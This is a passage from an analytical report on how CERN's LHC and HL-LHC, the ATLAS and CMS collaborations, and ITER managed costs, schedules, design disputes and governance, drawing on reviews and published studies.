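The Proton Synchrotron and the Super Proton Synchrotron, two older accelerators that served many smaller experiments, were to run less and then shut down for all of 2005. Some of their engineers and technicians moved to the LHC. CERN cut research on future accelerators to a minimum, including work on CLIC, a proposed linear collider. Rolf Landua, a CERN physicist, hoped to keep "a tiny niche of antimatter research alive".

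Physicists disagreed about whether the LHC justified cuts to other work. Ian Halliday, who ran the British funding agency for particle physics, said that CERN had heard for six years that the LHC was the priority and that other things might have to be sacrificed. Landua accepted that CERN would have no future without the LHC. Alvaro De Rújula, a CERN theorist, feared that cutting both research and development might be "suicidal". Michel Spiro, a member of CERN's scientific policy committee, found it "a bit frightening" that such a creative laboratory would concentrate on one project until 2010.

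Halliday has the stronger argument about the LHC itself, because a half-built collider produces no physics. But the cuts were probably more abrupt than necessary. If CERN had known in 1998 that a shortfall was coming, it could have spread the cuts over more years or scaled back the design while that was still cheap. Tracking gives managers time to choose, provided that they have the authority to move resources. CERN had that authority because about 85 percent of the accelerator's funding came from its own budget, but the LHC's detector collaborations lacked it because most of their equipment came from other institutions.

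### The upgrade in 2026

CERN is replacing more than 1.2 kilometres of the collider to create the High-Luminosity LHC, which is supposed to produce about ten times as many collisions in total. *Budget & Schedule management for HL-LHC* (Vandoni, 2022) describes how the project uses earned value throughout. The work is divided into 19 packages, and before anyone places an order, the project's budget officer checks that the plan contains the money for it. A central office with the equivalent of five full-time staff runs the system. If a component slips by more than six months, its team must formally request a change to the schedule.

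CERN has only partly applied some of the lessons of 2001. In October 2016, an outside panel found that the 951-million-franc baseline contained no cost contingency (Fischer, Gourlay and colleagues, 2016, *2nd CERN MAC Cost Review Report on the LIU and HI-LUMI Upgrade*). The baseline also left out CERN's own staff, which made it hard to trace why some work was late. Both exclusions were still in place in 2022, although CERN's annual accounts do include the staff.

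The project had no contingency, so it paid for overruns by reducing what it would build. By 2016 the estimate for civil engineering and technical infrastructure had risen from about 180 million francs to 254 million. To compensate, the managers halved the number of crab cavities (devices that deflect the beams to increase collisions) and ordered fewer magnets of one new type. They told the panel that performance would not suffer. The panel had no evidence against this but did not verify it. The stable baseline therefore does not by itself prove that costs were under control.

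The same review shows why the indices need interpretation. A companion project to upgrade the smaller accelerators that feed the LHC had a budget of 180.2 million francs, a schedule performance index (SPI) of 0.93 and a cost performance index (CPI) of 0.84. The standard formula gives a final cost of about 215 million francs. But Fischer and colleagues put the uncertainty at 3 percent below to 5 percent above the budget, because many estimates rested on existing equipment or bids already received, and because engineers were late in reporting finished work. Late reporting makes the CPI too low because the accounts include the cost of a finished task before its value is recorded.

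By March 2022 the budget for the High-Luminosity LHC, including in-kind contributions, was 1,087.9 million francs, and reviewers had endorsed a further 14.2 million. Later that year the cancellation of agreements with Russia reduced the expected in-kind contributions from about 129 million to 95 million, according to Brüning (2022), and CERN dropped two planned components. *Outcomes of the 8th HL-LHC Cost & Schedule Review* (Zerlauth, 2024) reported no major cost surprises over the previous year. Zerlauth (2025) put the budget at about $1.5 billion, with more than 80 percent already committed.

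Spending in 2025 was below plan, much as it had been before the crisis of 2001. The project spent 119.7 million of a revised 130.3 million francs, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). CERN as a whole ended the year 76.4 million francs better off than expected. This time, though, the laboratory told its member states that delay explained most of the difference. It had postponed about 67 million francs of purchases across several projects and saved only 1.9 million. Brouwer (2026), in *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*, attributed the delay mainly to the High-Luminosity LHC and the renovation of older equipment.

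The schedule has slipped more than the budget. In 2022 CERN planned to install the upgrade between 2026 and 2028. It switched the LHC off on 29 June 2026, seven and a half months later than it had planned two years earlier, and the shutdown is due to last until June 2030. Planners have already shortened the work from 51.5 months to 47, according to CERN's *Optimising HL-LHC activities for the LS3 schedule* (2025), so there is little room to absorb further problems.

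Some of the lost time has been useful. CERN built a 95-metre replica of the new magnet system above ground and planned to cool it in early 2024. Leaks in its electrical connections interrupted the cooling in 2025, and the team could not resume until early 2026. CERN's *Transition to deployment phase approaching* (2026) reports that engineers repaired the leaks and completely redesigned the connections for the tunnel. The test set back the project's schedule, but it exposed a fault before installation, when it was much easier to fix.

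By mid-2026, production of the main new focusing magnets at CERN was nearly complete, but three magnets from Italy needed rework and the first crab cavities for the tunnel were late. *HL LHC* (Nahn, 2026) describes the American contribution to the accelerator as comfortable on cost and schedule. The detector upgrades are under more pressure, and CERN calls the schedules for ATLAS and CMS "extremely challenging".

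### When the deliverable is unknown

Earned value suited the original LHC because much of the work was making the same parts repeatedly. The ring needed about 1,250 main bending magnets and 400 main focusing magnets. CERN had chosen niobium-titanium over niobium-tin as the superconductor because several companies already sold it, whereas niobium-tin could allow stronger magnets but was not yet an industrial product. By the time the factories started, engineers knew what counted as a finished magnet and roughly what it should cost.

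The upgrade does use niobium-tin, including in a new 11-tesla bending magnet that CERN was developing. The team had completed 85 percent of the planned value when the assembled magnets failed their test at low temperature. The last report before the test showed the work as nearly done, but the failure left CERN without a usable magnet. Vandoni concludes that when failure comes at the end, "Earned Value becomes meaningless".

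Resetting the figure to zero would also have been wrong, because the team still had tools, parts and knowledge. But nobody could value these until someone found out why the magnets had failed. Vandoni's solution was to stop the old plan, keep enough money to honour existing contracts and return the rest to the reserve. The team would then receive a limited budget and a fixed time to look for the cause. The managers would wait until after that to decide what they could reuse and write a new plan with new values.

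The search for the cause has no deliverable to count, so the plan spreads the budget evenly over the available time, which project managers call "level of effort". Earned value then rises with the calendar, and the schedule performance index (SPI) stays at 1 whether the team finds the cause in the first week or never finds it. Fischer and colleagues warned that such assumptions make the system less useful for managing a project, and Bonnal would limit them to fewer than 5 percent of activities. In exploratory research, level-of-effort activities could easily make up most of the work.

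CERN uses earned value to monitor the budgets of some research, including its programme to develop stronger magnets for future colliders (Riddone, 2023). This is sensible for work that managers can specify, such as buying superconductor or building a test coil. Earned value can show that the team has built and tested the coil on time and at the expected cost, but the coil earns the same value whether or not it reaches the intended field.

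The usual advice for large facilities, to settle the design before construction starts, is good for a tunnel or a magnet factory. *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010), a European Commission expert group report, identified late design changes as the most significant cause of past delays and cost increases. In research, however, changing the plan is often the right response to a result. A scientist who shows in March that an approach cannot work may save colleagues years of effort, but would be credited with no progress under a plan that called for a working device by December.

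## Deciding without a chain of command in ATLAS and CMS

The physicists who lead ATLAS and CMS cannot move money and engineers around as CERN did to finish the LHC. Most of the people who build and run the detectors work for universities and national laboratories, so they answer to employers and funders in their own countries. ATLAS had about 3,000 scientific authors from 183 institutions in 41 countries when Merz and Sorgner studied it for *Organizational complexity in big science* (2022). CMS has more than 6,000 members and, according to Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, 238 institutes.

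### Votes, agreements and shared bills

ATLAS dates from 1992, when CERN urged four groups of physicists with rival detector designs to join forces. Two of them merged. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) reports that the two groups largely agreed on the physics but each wanted its own technology. Before the merger, someone proposed a "parity commission" to protect both sides' interests. The plan failed because participants saw it as a step towards central control.

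The highest authority in ATLAS is the collaboration board, in which every institution has one vote, whatever its size or contribution. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, which means 122 votes if all 183 institutions take part. The board elects a spokesperson, who represents the experiment and arbitrates when asked but has no formal authority over the members. A smaller executive board reviews schedules, milestones and the use of money and staff. Working groups do most of the technical study, but they can only make recommendations, and their coordinators, called conveners, cannot give orders.

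Votes usually confirm what members have already agreed. The collaboration meets for a week several times a year, and the working groups present their results to everyone. The collaboration board meets at the end of the week, so that the institutions' representatives have heard the arguments before they vote.

Two other officers connect ATLAS to CERN, and a senior ATLAS member told Merz and Sorgner that both have to be CERN staff. The technical coordinator deals with the collider's operators and the experiment's on-site infrastructure, and the resources coordinator handles the shared budget. CMS also has a spokesperson and conveners, according to *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas* (2013). Americans then made up 27 percent of CMS authors and held 8 of its 18 physics group convener posts. In ATLAS, they made up 20 percent of authors and held 3 of the 16 posts.

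A memorandum of understanding sets out what each institution will contribute, but nobody can enforce it in court. ITER's members also contribute components, but under much more formal agreements. Most funding agencies signed the ATLAS memorandum in June 1998, and the last signed in February 2000, when most of the detector's systems were already under construction. In September 1998 one ATLAS institute planned to save money by departing from the agreed design of its component. The other members argued strongly against the plan but had no other way to stop it.

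Decisions about money also depended on persuasion. In February 2001, a few months before CERN discovered its own overrun, a new estimate showed that ATLAS had about 20 percent less money than it needed to finish. The collaboration had no other programmes to cut, so it decided to start with an incomplete detector, which would be good enough for the collider's first, less intense collisions, and to add the missing parts later.

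Running costs get closer scrutiny because members share many of them. The funding agencies meet CERN's management in a Resources Review Board, and in August 2001 a Scrutiny Group began checking cost estimates for the board. The group's 15 members came from CERN and from agencies and institutes in several countries. CERN's *M&O Scrutiny Group Report (April 2002 RRB)* (2002) describes how they worked. They received estimates in three categories: costs that a whole experiment shares, such as power and secretaries; the costs of single subsystems; and CERN's own support. They removed items that belonged to construction and applied rules of thumb to the subsystem costs. For example, maintaining standard electronics should cost about 5 percent of their value a year.

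ATLAS expected its shared costs to rise from 1.2 million francs in 2002 to 12.8 million in 2007. The Scrutiny Group found the estimates reasonable but advised the board to endorse only those for the first two years, since the later figures depended on when the collider would be ready. It also concluded that CERN's list of its own contributions was missing items, and recommended that the board ask for a complete list. The group could not cut anyone's budget, but it gave the agencies an independent check on the experiments' cost estimates. It also made the experiments present their figures in similar formats, so the agencies could compare them.

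ATLAS became more formal as it grew from 414 participants to more than 3,000. Sociologists who studied earlier experiments at CERN found few written rules, but most of the 30 ATLAS members Merz and Sorgner interviewed called their collaboration bureaucratic. One senior scientist recalled that in earlier experiments members exchanged opinions about who should coordinate the physics and then voted. ATLAS has a search committee, a shortlist of three and an election, "just like in parliament". Merz and Sorgner argue that such rules help keep a large collaboration democratic, because informal decisions favour people with good contacts. Their argument is persuasive because members of a collaboration this large cannot all know each other personally.

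### Choosing a calorimeter

The hardest decisions came early, when ATLAS had to choose between technologies that nobody had yet tried at this scale. The detector is 45 metres long, weighs about 7,000 tons and sits in a cavern 100 metres underground. The collaboration could test individual components but not build a prototype of the whole detector, and installed parts would be extremely difficult to replace.

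One choice concerned the calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles. Metal plates turn each particle into a shower of others, and a sensing material between the plates records the shower. For the sensing material in the outer part, some groups wanted liquid argon and others wanted plastic tiles that emit light. In February 1993 ATLAS set up a review panel with representatives of the competing proposals and neutral members from other subsystems. Some ATLAS panels also included outside scientists.

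Each side had to circulate its documents in advance. It then sent the other side critical questions in writing and received answers at the next meeting. Any member of ATLAS could read the exchanges and join in. The panel had meant to compare the designs by computer simulation, but each group had built different assumptions into its simulations, so the panel decided to wait for tests of prototypes.

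Meanwhile, another panel's choice meant that the inner detector, which tracks particles near the collision point, would contain more material than the calorimeter groups had expected. Particles would start to shower inside it and lose energy before the calorimeter could measure them. Some calorimeter scientists therefore proposed detecting these early showers in front of the calorimeter and correcting for the lost energy.

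In September 1993 the panel recommended a hybrid calorimeter, which physicists then considered revolutionary. In the finished detector, liquid argon fills the inner sections and tiles make up the outer ones. The panel wanted another year of study for the part closest to the beam, and made its recommendation for that part in September 1994. ATLAS approved the detailed design in December 1996, almost four years after the panel began.

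A hybrid may well have been the best engineering solution. It also let both sides keep working on their own technology, which matters in a collaboration where a disappointed group can leave and take its money and staff with it. Consensus could therefore produce a detector with too many different parts, and there is some evidence that this happened in ATLAS. In 1995 a panel removed one technology from the inner detector to simplify it, and a task force set up to save money recommended fewer and more uniform components throughout.

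The task force also had to deal with a change to the large magnet, which ATLAS had reduced from 12 coils and an inner bore of 10 metres to 8 coils and 9.4 metres because of the cost and risk. This left the other subsystems with 90 percent of the space they had expected, and the inner detector's electronics no longer fitted. The task force made room for cables and cooling pipes by opening gaps between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer, the outermost subsystem. The cables then picked up electrical noise near the power supplies and needed shielding, which added material that could disturb the calorimeter. Each of these problems required more meetings between groups that had agreed on their boundaries only a year or so before.

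### The muon revolt

The muon spectrometer measures muons, which are like electrons but heavier and pass through the rest of the detector. Its review panel began in July 1993 and worked differently, listening to presentations of three designs without questioning them closely. When someone raised a question again, the panel referred them to the record of an earlier meeting.

The ATLAS spokesperson warned the panel that the rest of the collaboration had a right to follow its work, but the panel carried on as before. In December 1993 it recommended one design and made little effort to explain why. The losing groups revolted. One influential member wrote that their years of work deserved "at least one line of comment" on what was wrong with their designs.

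A closer look showed that the recommended design was slightly better on paper but that the panel had ignored serious problems with production and installation. Scientists working on the rival designs had known about these problems and tried to solve them. The collaboration board rejected the recommendation, the only time it has overruled a review panel. An independent convener then brought the groups together, and by April 1994 they had agreed on a new design that combined features of all three.

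A director with real authority could have replaced the panel in 1993 and saved several months, but could also have accepted the panel's advice and ordered everyone to build the flawed design. ATLAS avoided building it because the losing groups could read the proposals, object in public and appeal to a board that the panel did not control.

### Evidence from the archives

Tuertscher and colleagues argue that these public disputes settled individual choices and also spread knowledge between groups, without any manager deciding who should know what. Physicists had to learn how other subsystems worked before they could attack a rival design or defend their own. Tuertscher and colleagues call the result "interlaced knowledge" and argue that it helped people notice conflicts before assembly.

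The cooling system is their best example. Engineers planned to cool the inner detector with binary ice, a liquid full of ice crystals, because it removes heat very well. Scientists from other subsystems warned that it could impair their own equipment, which alerted a task force to the risk of water leaks. In November 1997 the task force proposed a different cooling system that also used less material.

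The study relies mostly on records from the time, so it depends less on memory than most histories of large projects. It uses minutes of 68 collaboration board meetings and 155 executive board meetings, documents from 40 review panel meetings and an archive of 128,015 emails. It also included 12 visits and 108 interviews, with the interviews used mainly to check and explain the findings from the records.

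To test their explanation, they compared the calorimeter and muon groups. They first measured how much each group justified its choices, using 2,419 internal notes and a method called latent semantic analysis. This turns each document into a list of numbers, or vector, according to the words in it and the words that tend to occur near them. They made another vector for expressions such as "because", "therefore" and "due to", and calculated how closely the two matched:

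similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

Here A is the document's vector and B is the search words' vector. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The authors averaged the values for each group.

They then mapped who knew what, linking two of the 456 fields of expertise in the notes if someone in the group had written about both. The density of this network is the number of links divided by the 103,740 possible links. A group of narrow specialists has a low-density network.

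The calorimeter group scored high on justification from the start, while the muon group scored low until the revolt and then caught up. Each group's network density followed much the same pattern, and a second way of measuring the networks gave consistent results. The final analysis covered delays in the project's own tracking database.

| | Calorimeter | Muon spectrometer |
|---|---|---|
| Design tasks delayed by unexpected technical problems | 9 percent | 14 percent |
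| Average delay of design tasks | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |

Tuertscher and colleagues read these figures as a sign that public argument reduced faults during assembly. But the figures measure delays in design work, not the number of parts that failed to fit.

The muon group also had other reasons to be late. It had to start again with a new design in 1994 and then rework its layout after the magnet shrank. The tracking database begins only in 1997, when the muon group was justifying its choices about as much as the calorimeter group. Any effect of poor scrutiny on the recorded delays must therefore come from three or four years earlier. The muon spectrometer may have been harder to design, or weaker organisation in the group may have caused both the poor scrutiny and the delays. A document's similarity to words such as "because" is also only a rough measure of how hard people question one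 another.

The authors accept that their comparison cannot prove causation, although they think the detailed history points to it. They presented their findings to ATLAS members, who agreed with them. That agreement is useful support for the facts but weaker support for the explanation, which flatters the members. The study gives good evidence that open review spread knowledge and caught particular mistakes, such as the flaws in the first muon design, but much weaker evidence about how many months this saved.

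### From an analysis to a paper

ATLAS reviews its physics results in a similar way. *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication Process* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps for a journal paper. Suppose some physicists want to measure how often Higgs bosons decay in a particular way. They form an analysis team within a working group, whose conveners oversee the work. An editorial board joins them at the start, before the team has written a draft. The board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form.

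The draft then goes to the whole collaboration, and any member can comment. The team discusses the comments with the editorial board at an approval meeting and revises the paper, which goes to the whole collaboration again. After a closure meeting, nobody may edit it further. The chair of the publication committee signs it off, and then the spokesperson or a delegate makes a final review. The spokesperson is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of everything ATLAS publishes and can stop a paper from going out under the collaboration's name, despite having no power to tell physicists what to study.

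The paper goes to a public preprint server and a journal only after that, and the journal's referees review it again. CERN does not normally referee a paper itself when a large collaboration has reviewed it thoroughly.

An administrative team called the Physics Office saves the authors some work by submitting the paper, corresponding with the journal and preparing the author list. Software checks the formatting of each draft. It also compares the names and affiliations in the journal's proofs with the originals, which would be slow and tedious to do by hand for thousands of names.

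ATLAS publishes a lot despite all these steps. CERN's *ATLAS Papers* collection listed 1,463 papers on 27 April 2026, some of which do not report physics results. It had listed 1,387 in April 2025, so ATLAS added 76 papers in just over a year, or nearly three every two weeks. CERN's *CMS Papers* collection listed 1,333 in July 2024.

The review can nevertheless take a long time. In a statement on how it recognises individuals, ATLAS (2020) gives no typical duration but acknowledges that approval and writing can continue after a student or postdoctoral researcher has left. Teams can release preliminary results as conference notes, and students may include their own unpublished results in their theses. ATLAS also encourages shorter papers, particularly on technical subjects. These measures help young physicists show their work to employers but do not speed up the main review.

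Review can also discourage new methods. One doctoral student told Merz and Sorgner that a new algorithm had given results "almost twice as good" as the standard tool. Other groups replied that the algorithm was more complicated, and the student's working group did not adopt it. Testing it fully would have delayed publication. Choosing the standard tool may have been sensible, because specialists already understood its faults and could compare its results across analyses. But ATLAS concedes that long approvals for unusual methods may "curb creativity".

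### The check that a second experiment provides

Everyone in ATLAS relies on the same detector and much of the same software, so an error in either could mislead all the internal reviewers, however many rounds of comments they make. CMS provides a separate check. Tuertscher, Garud and Nordberg (2007), in *The Emergence of Architecture*, note that the two experiments started from the same physics requirements and arrived at completely different designs. A false signal caused by a fault in the ATLAS calorimeter is therefore very unlikely to appear in CMS as well. Both experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made the discovery much more convincing than a result from either alone.

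ATLAS and CMS are not fully independent. They use the same collider, and a mistake in the theory they share could make both results wrong. Using a second experiment as a check is also expensive, since ATLAS alone had a notional cost of $1 billion. It makes most sense when a discovery is important and nobody else can repeat the experiment.

CMS is of limited use for judging how ATLAS makes decisions, because both experiments succeeded. Research on their management therefore lacks a failed collaboration of similar size for comparison. Boisot, in *Generating Knowledge in a Connected World*, suggests that trust and shared work on the detector hold ATLAS together. He compares the detector to a roundabout, where drivers adjust to one another instead of following traffic lights. This hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would mean looking for a collaboration that had the same trust and shared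 purpose and still broke up.

ATLAS also had advantages that many projects lack. Its members had similar training and agreed on what they were looking for. A group that lost a vote had few other places to look for the Higgs boson, which gave it a strong reason to accept the decision and stay. The same voting rules might be much less effective at keeping people in a collaboration in a field with many possible employers and research questions.

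### Service work and three thousand authors

ATLAS cannot dismiss a physicist from a university, but it controls access to its data, its author list and invitations to speak for it at conferences. It uses this control to get members to do unpopular work.

Someone has to watch the detector at night, maintain the software and install new equipment. Volunteers did this in smaller experiments. ATLAS now gives credits for such service work and sets each institution an annual quota in proportion to its number of authors. Each institution decides who does the work, so ATLAS does not have to assign every shift centrally.

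Credits also help to determine who speaks at conferences. One committee maintains a database of candidates, and another chooses among them. The ranking takes account of contributions, nominations and the time since a member's last talk, and since September 2020 members have also been able to volunteer for particular talks. This is fairer than asking friends, but sometimes none of the eligible candidates wants to go, and the organisers have to ask the management to approve someone else. The credits are also imperfect. A student who worked on software told Merz and Sorgner that people could not claim all the credits they had earned because ATLAS did not have enough to give out.

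Nearly everyone in the collaboration shares the credit for a physics paper. ATLAS lists all its authors alphabetically, whatever each person did. One paper published in 2026 has 2,924 authors, according to White Rose Research Online, a British university repository. ATLAS argues that a result depends on everyone who built and calibrated the detector, wrote the software or simulated the collisions. If only the final analysts were named, fewer people might want to do the other work.

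The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell from a paper who had the idea and who never read the paper. Internal notes record what each member of the analysis team contributed, but only ATLAS members can see them. Employers therefore depend heavily on letters of reference and on the posts a candidate has held. ATLAS gives awards for doctoral theses, but only to five or six of its roughly 1,200 doctoral students each year. A survey of the whole collaboration found that members were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elections, but less satisfied with how transparently individual leaders appoint people to junior coordinating posts. These posts are among those a young physicist most needs to stand out.

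In 2019 ATLAS asked a group of members whether people should be allowed to publish technical papers under their own names using the collaboration's simulated data. After four months the group advised against it, fearing that people would develop quick new tools instead of doing tedious calibration, and would quarrel over who belonged on each paper. These concerns are reasonable, because every result depends on the calibration. But senior physicists with permanent jobs can wait for recognition much more easily than a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends next year.

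## Joining components from seven members at ITER

Members supply most of ITER's parts as in-kind contributions, as they do for ATLAS, and nobody can dismiss a member for delivering late. But ITER's members are governments, industrial companies make most of the parts, and the finished machine needs a nuclear licence. ITER has a much larger central organisation than ATLAS, yet it has had far more trouble making its parts fit together.

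### Seven agencies and one machine

The ITER Organization, the central body in southern France, owns the project and is its nuclear operator. It sets the final designs, manages the international schedule and assembles the machine, but buys few of the large parts itself. Each of the seven members has a domestic agency with its own staff and budget, which signs contracts directly with industry. *The ITER Project* (Bigot, 2016), testimony to the US Congress by ITER's then director-general, put the agencies' share of the machine's value at 90 percent. The ITER Council, made up of senior officials from the seven members, governs the project and meets at least twice a year.

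The members wanted their own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they divided even single systems among themselves. Science (2014) reported that six countries were making superconducting cable for the magnets. South Korea and Europe were each building part of the vacuum vessel, the 5,000-tonne steel chamber that will hold the plasma.

Each of the vessel's nine sectors weighs 440 tonnes. Before a sector goes into the reactor pit, crews surround it with thermal shield panels, which keep heat away from the cold magnets, and attach two magnet coils of about 310 tonnes each. They align everything to within millimetres. This assembly is called a sector module. ITER's *Sector module insertion* describes one with a vessel sector and panels from South Korea and coils from Europe and Japan. If a Korean factory makes a sector slightly out of shape, the crew in France may find out only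 when it tries to join the sector to its neighbour.

### How a design change stalls

Suppose ITER's designers find that a pipe on one member's component would hit a bracket on another's, and decide to move the pipe. The first member's agency has already signed a contract for the component, so its supplier asks for €5 million more. ITER credits the member with the value agreed in its Procurement Arrangement, whatever the component finally costs. The agency would therefore pay the €5 million alone for a change that benefits all seven members, so it has good reason to object.

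The director-general can insist on the new design but does not control the agency's budget. The agency can also ask its government's delegates to support it in the Council, which in 2013 acted only on unanimous decisions. Meanwhile, the member making the bracket cannot safely finish its drawings, and the assembly crew needs both parts. If the delay costs each of the other six members €500,000 a month, it costs more than the disputed change after two months, but no one who pays for the delay has the power to end it.

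A real design dispute stopped work on the reactor's circular foundations in June 2013, and construction did not resume for eight months.

Changes from outside explain only part of the rise in the estimated cost of the American contribution. *Fusion Energy* (2014), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the estimate rose from $1.1 billion in 2006 to $3.9 billion in 2013, while the expected completion date slipped from 2013 to 2033. One reason among several for the first increase was a 2007 review of the whole ITER design, which changed the requirements for American components. But the largest later additions were about $770 million because engineers now understood the components better and $681 million for contingency, some of which covered the risk that other members would be late with things the Americans needed.

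The US Department of Energy could not set a baseline for its own contribution because it did not trust the international schedule. The schedule still put first plasma in 2020, so the department told its project office to assume 2023 and plan its deliveries independently. This was sensible for the United States, but it meant that the project and one of its members were working to different dates.

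### The 2013 assessment

ITER's founding agreement requires a management assessment every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the one completed in October 2013. The Council let only a few senior managers and Council members read it, but the summary leaked to the *New Yorker*. *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today, 2014) quotes the assessment's warning that the project "could drift out of control".

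Madia's team criticised the Council as well as the managers. It found that politics often swayed the Council's votes and that the unanimity rule had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The central organisation had too many senior managers, partly because staff nationalities had to reflect each member's share of the funding. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes the summary's description of an academic culture in which debates dragged on and "key decisions lacked ownership".

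The team made 11 recommendations:

1. Create a project culture.
2. Replace the director-general sooner than planned.
3. Make the director-general answerable for settling conflicts.
4. Cut the number of senior managers.
5. Strengthen systems engineering, the work of making all the subsystems function as one machine.
6. Build a strong culture of nuclear safety.
7. Draw up a realistic schedule.
8. Bring the interests of the central organisation and the domestic agencies into line.
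9. Reduce bureaucracy.
10. Make better use of human resources.
11. Respond better to outside assessments.

The last recommendation mattered because an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Robert Iotti, who became chair of the Council in 2014, said the difference this time was the Council's attitude. ITER (2014) announced that in February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation.

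People inside the project disagreed about who was responsible. Osamu Motojima, the director-general, said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best candidate regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had been free to do so but had not always resisted political pressure. He also said that some of the obstacles were outside Motojima's control, and called the antagonism between the centre and the agencies one of the biggest problems. According to *Science*, agencies in a dispute sometimes bypassed the managers and used the Council to put pressure on them.

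Madia's team did not measure how many months of delay the unanimity rule had caused, so its finding about the rule is a judgement. Its account of the conflicts is more reliable, because Iotti and Motojima both accepted the recommendations. Europe's own agency also had problems. The consultancy Ernst & Young told the European Parliament in 2013 that the agency had been "not fit for operation" when it became independent in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

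### The 2015 reforms

Bigot became director-general in March 2015, on condition that every member accepted his action plan. He set up an Executive Project Board of himself, his two deputies and the heads of the seven agencies to settle technical questions where one member's parts met another's. The two agencies arguing over the pipe both had seats on the board, and could now take the dispute there without waiting for the next Council meeting.

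A Reserve Fund paid for necessary design changes. This was probably the most useful reform for disputes like the one over the pipe, because the agency would no longer have to pay for a change that benefited everyone. Bigot also combined central and agency staff in Project Teams for the buildings, the vacuum vessel and the cryogenic equipment that cools the magnets.

The fourth reform was a single schedule linking more than 200,000 activities across manufacturing, construction and assembly. ITER worked on it with the agencies and their suppliers for eight months, and Bigot presented it to the Council in November 2015. The Council adopted it as a reference for the next two years and chose 29 milestones to measure the project's progress.

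The Council also appointed 14 experts to review the schedule. According to Bigot, they found "substantial improvement in project performance" and much better cooperation between the centre and the agencies. He had reason to emphasise the praise, because he was reporting to a Congress in which a senior senator had threatened to cut off ITER's money. But he also reported that the experts thought the rules for using the Reserve Fund were too narrow. They warned that the schedule could not yet be considered reliable, because it contained no contingency and some risks were bound to materialise.

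The members then had to fit the schedule to their budgets. The experts thought assembling the machine in stages would delay the most important experiments by a few years. But it would reduce the money needed between 2017 and 2019, when some agencies were short of funds, and let engineers tackle the technical problems one at a time. The 2016 baseline was therefore partly a political compromise, though it was based on careful technical work.

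### Milestones met and a baseline lost

In November 2017, the Council confirmed that ITER and the agencies had achieved every milestone it had approved for 2016 and 2017 (*ITER Update*, 2017). Despite this apparent sign that the reforms had worked, the chair of the Council called the 2016 baseline "no longer workable" in ITER's annual report for 2023.

Both statements can be true because the 29 milestones covered little of a project with more than 200,000 activities. Some marked the signing of a contract or the hiring of staff. *The European Contribution to ITER* (Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues, 2018), an evaluation for the European Commission, explains that ITER updated its list of milestones every year and added detail as it went along. This is a normal way to plan, but a project can meet its updated milestones and still fall behind its original finishing date.

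The overall figures were less reassuring. In April 2016 the reviewers estimated that about 40 percent of the work needed for a first plasma was complete. In November 2017 ITER put the figure at 49 percent. At that rate, the rest would have taken until late 2026, but the baseline called for a first plasma at the end of 2025. This is a rough check, because large projects rarely advance at a steady rate and the two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing, but it suggests that the schedule had little room for a serious problem.

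Two serious problems followed. Welding had distorted the edges where the vessel sectors meet, and the thermal shield's cooling pipes leaked because chloride had corroded them. Crews spent 18 months assembling the first sector module and lowered it into the pit in May 2022. Engineers already knew that the edges were the wrong shape, but they then reassessed the plan and decided that joining the sectors in the pit would be too difficult. Crews lifted the module out in July 2023.

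Contractors repaired the distorted edges by adding weld metal and machining them to the right shape. They also began to replace the pipes on seven sets of thermal shield panels and to remake another two sets completely.

The annual report also lists the pandemic, late manufacturing of new kinds of components and difficulties during assembly as causes. The pandemic can explain why suppliers delivered late, but it does not explain distorted steel and corroded pipes well. *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025), a set of slides by ITER's chief scientist, adds problems with the regulator and "unrealistic plans", neither of which the annual report lists. This admission deserves weight because it comes from an insider, and especially because the experts had warned about the lack of contingency nine years earlier.

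The 2015 reforms dealt mainly with authority, money and dates, and did not ensure that the parts fitted, because the defects were failures of manufacturing and checking. Even with an integrated schedule for delivering vessel sectors, someone still has to measure each sector and be willing to reject it, which is hard when a rejection delays everyone else. The reforms may well have prevented other delays.

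### Repairs and a new baseline

Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in 2022, had previously worked on the project from a member's side. Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* records that he became acting director of the European agency in March 2015.

Under Barabaschi, ITER paid more attention to quality. It surveyed people across the project and interviewed experts from CERN and NASA. In April 2023 it held a four-day meeting at which technical staff discussed quality problems openly and agreed on eight priority recommendations. A task force tracked the repairs. To clarify who was responsible for what, ITER also began moving to a matrix structure, in which staff belong to a specialist department but work for a particular project. It renegotiated the main assembly contracts on the advice of an outside panel. By the end of 2023 the central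 organisation had 1,102 staff, almost twice the 565 it had in 2014.

The Council accepted Baseline 2024 in June of that year as a working reference while the members examined the details. The plan reduces assembly from four stages to two. Research is due to start in 2034, and the first campaign should last 27 months.

Comparing first-plasma dates overstates the delay. The first plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test at 100,000 amperes, less than 1 percent of the machine's design current, after which crews would have opened the machine to install more components. The campaign that starts in 2034 is supposed to reach the full 15 million amperes. The date for full magnetic energy is a fairer comparison, and it moved back by three years.

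The new plan also reduces some technical risks. ITER will test several magnet coils at their operating temperature before using them. It has replaced the toxic beryllium on the inner wall with tungsten. It also plans to weld all nine vessel sectors at the same time instead of joining them in groups of three. This change should help control the kind of distortion that spoiled the first attempt.

Assembly has gone well since then. Crews installed a module on 10 April 2025, three weeks ahead of the new schedule (ITER, 2025). After they installed the sixth in July 2026, ITER (2026) moved the expected date for the last module from December 2027 to mid-2027.

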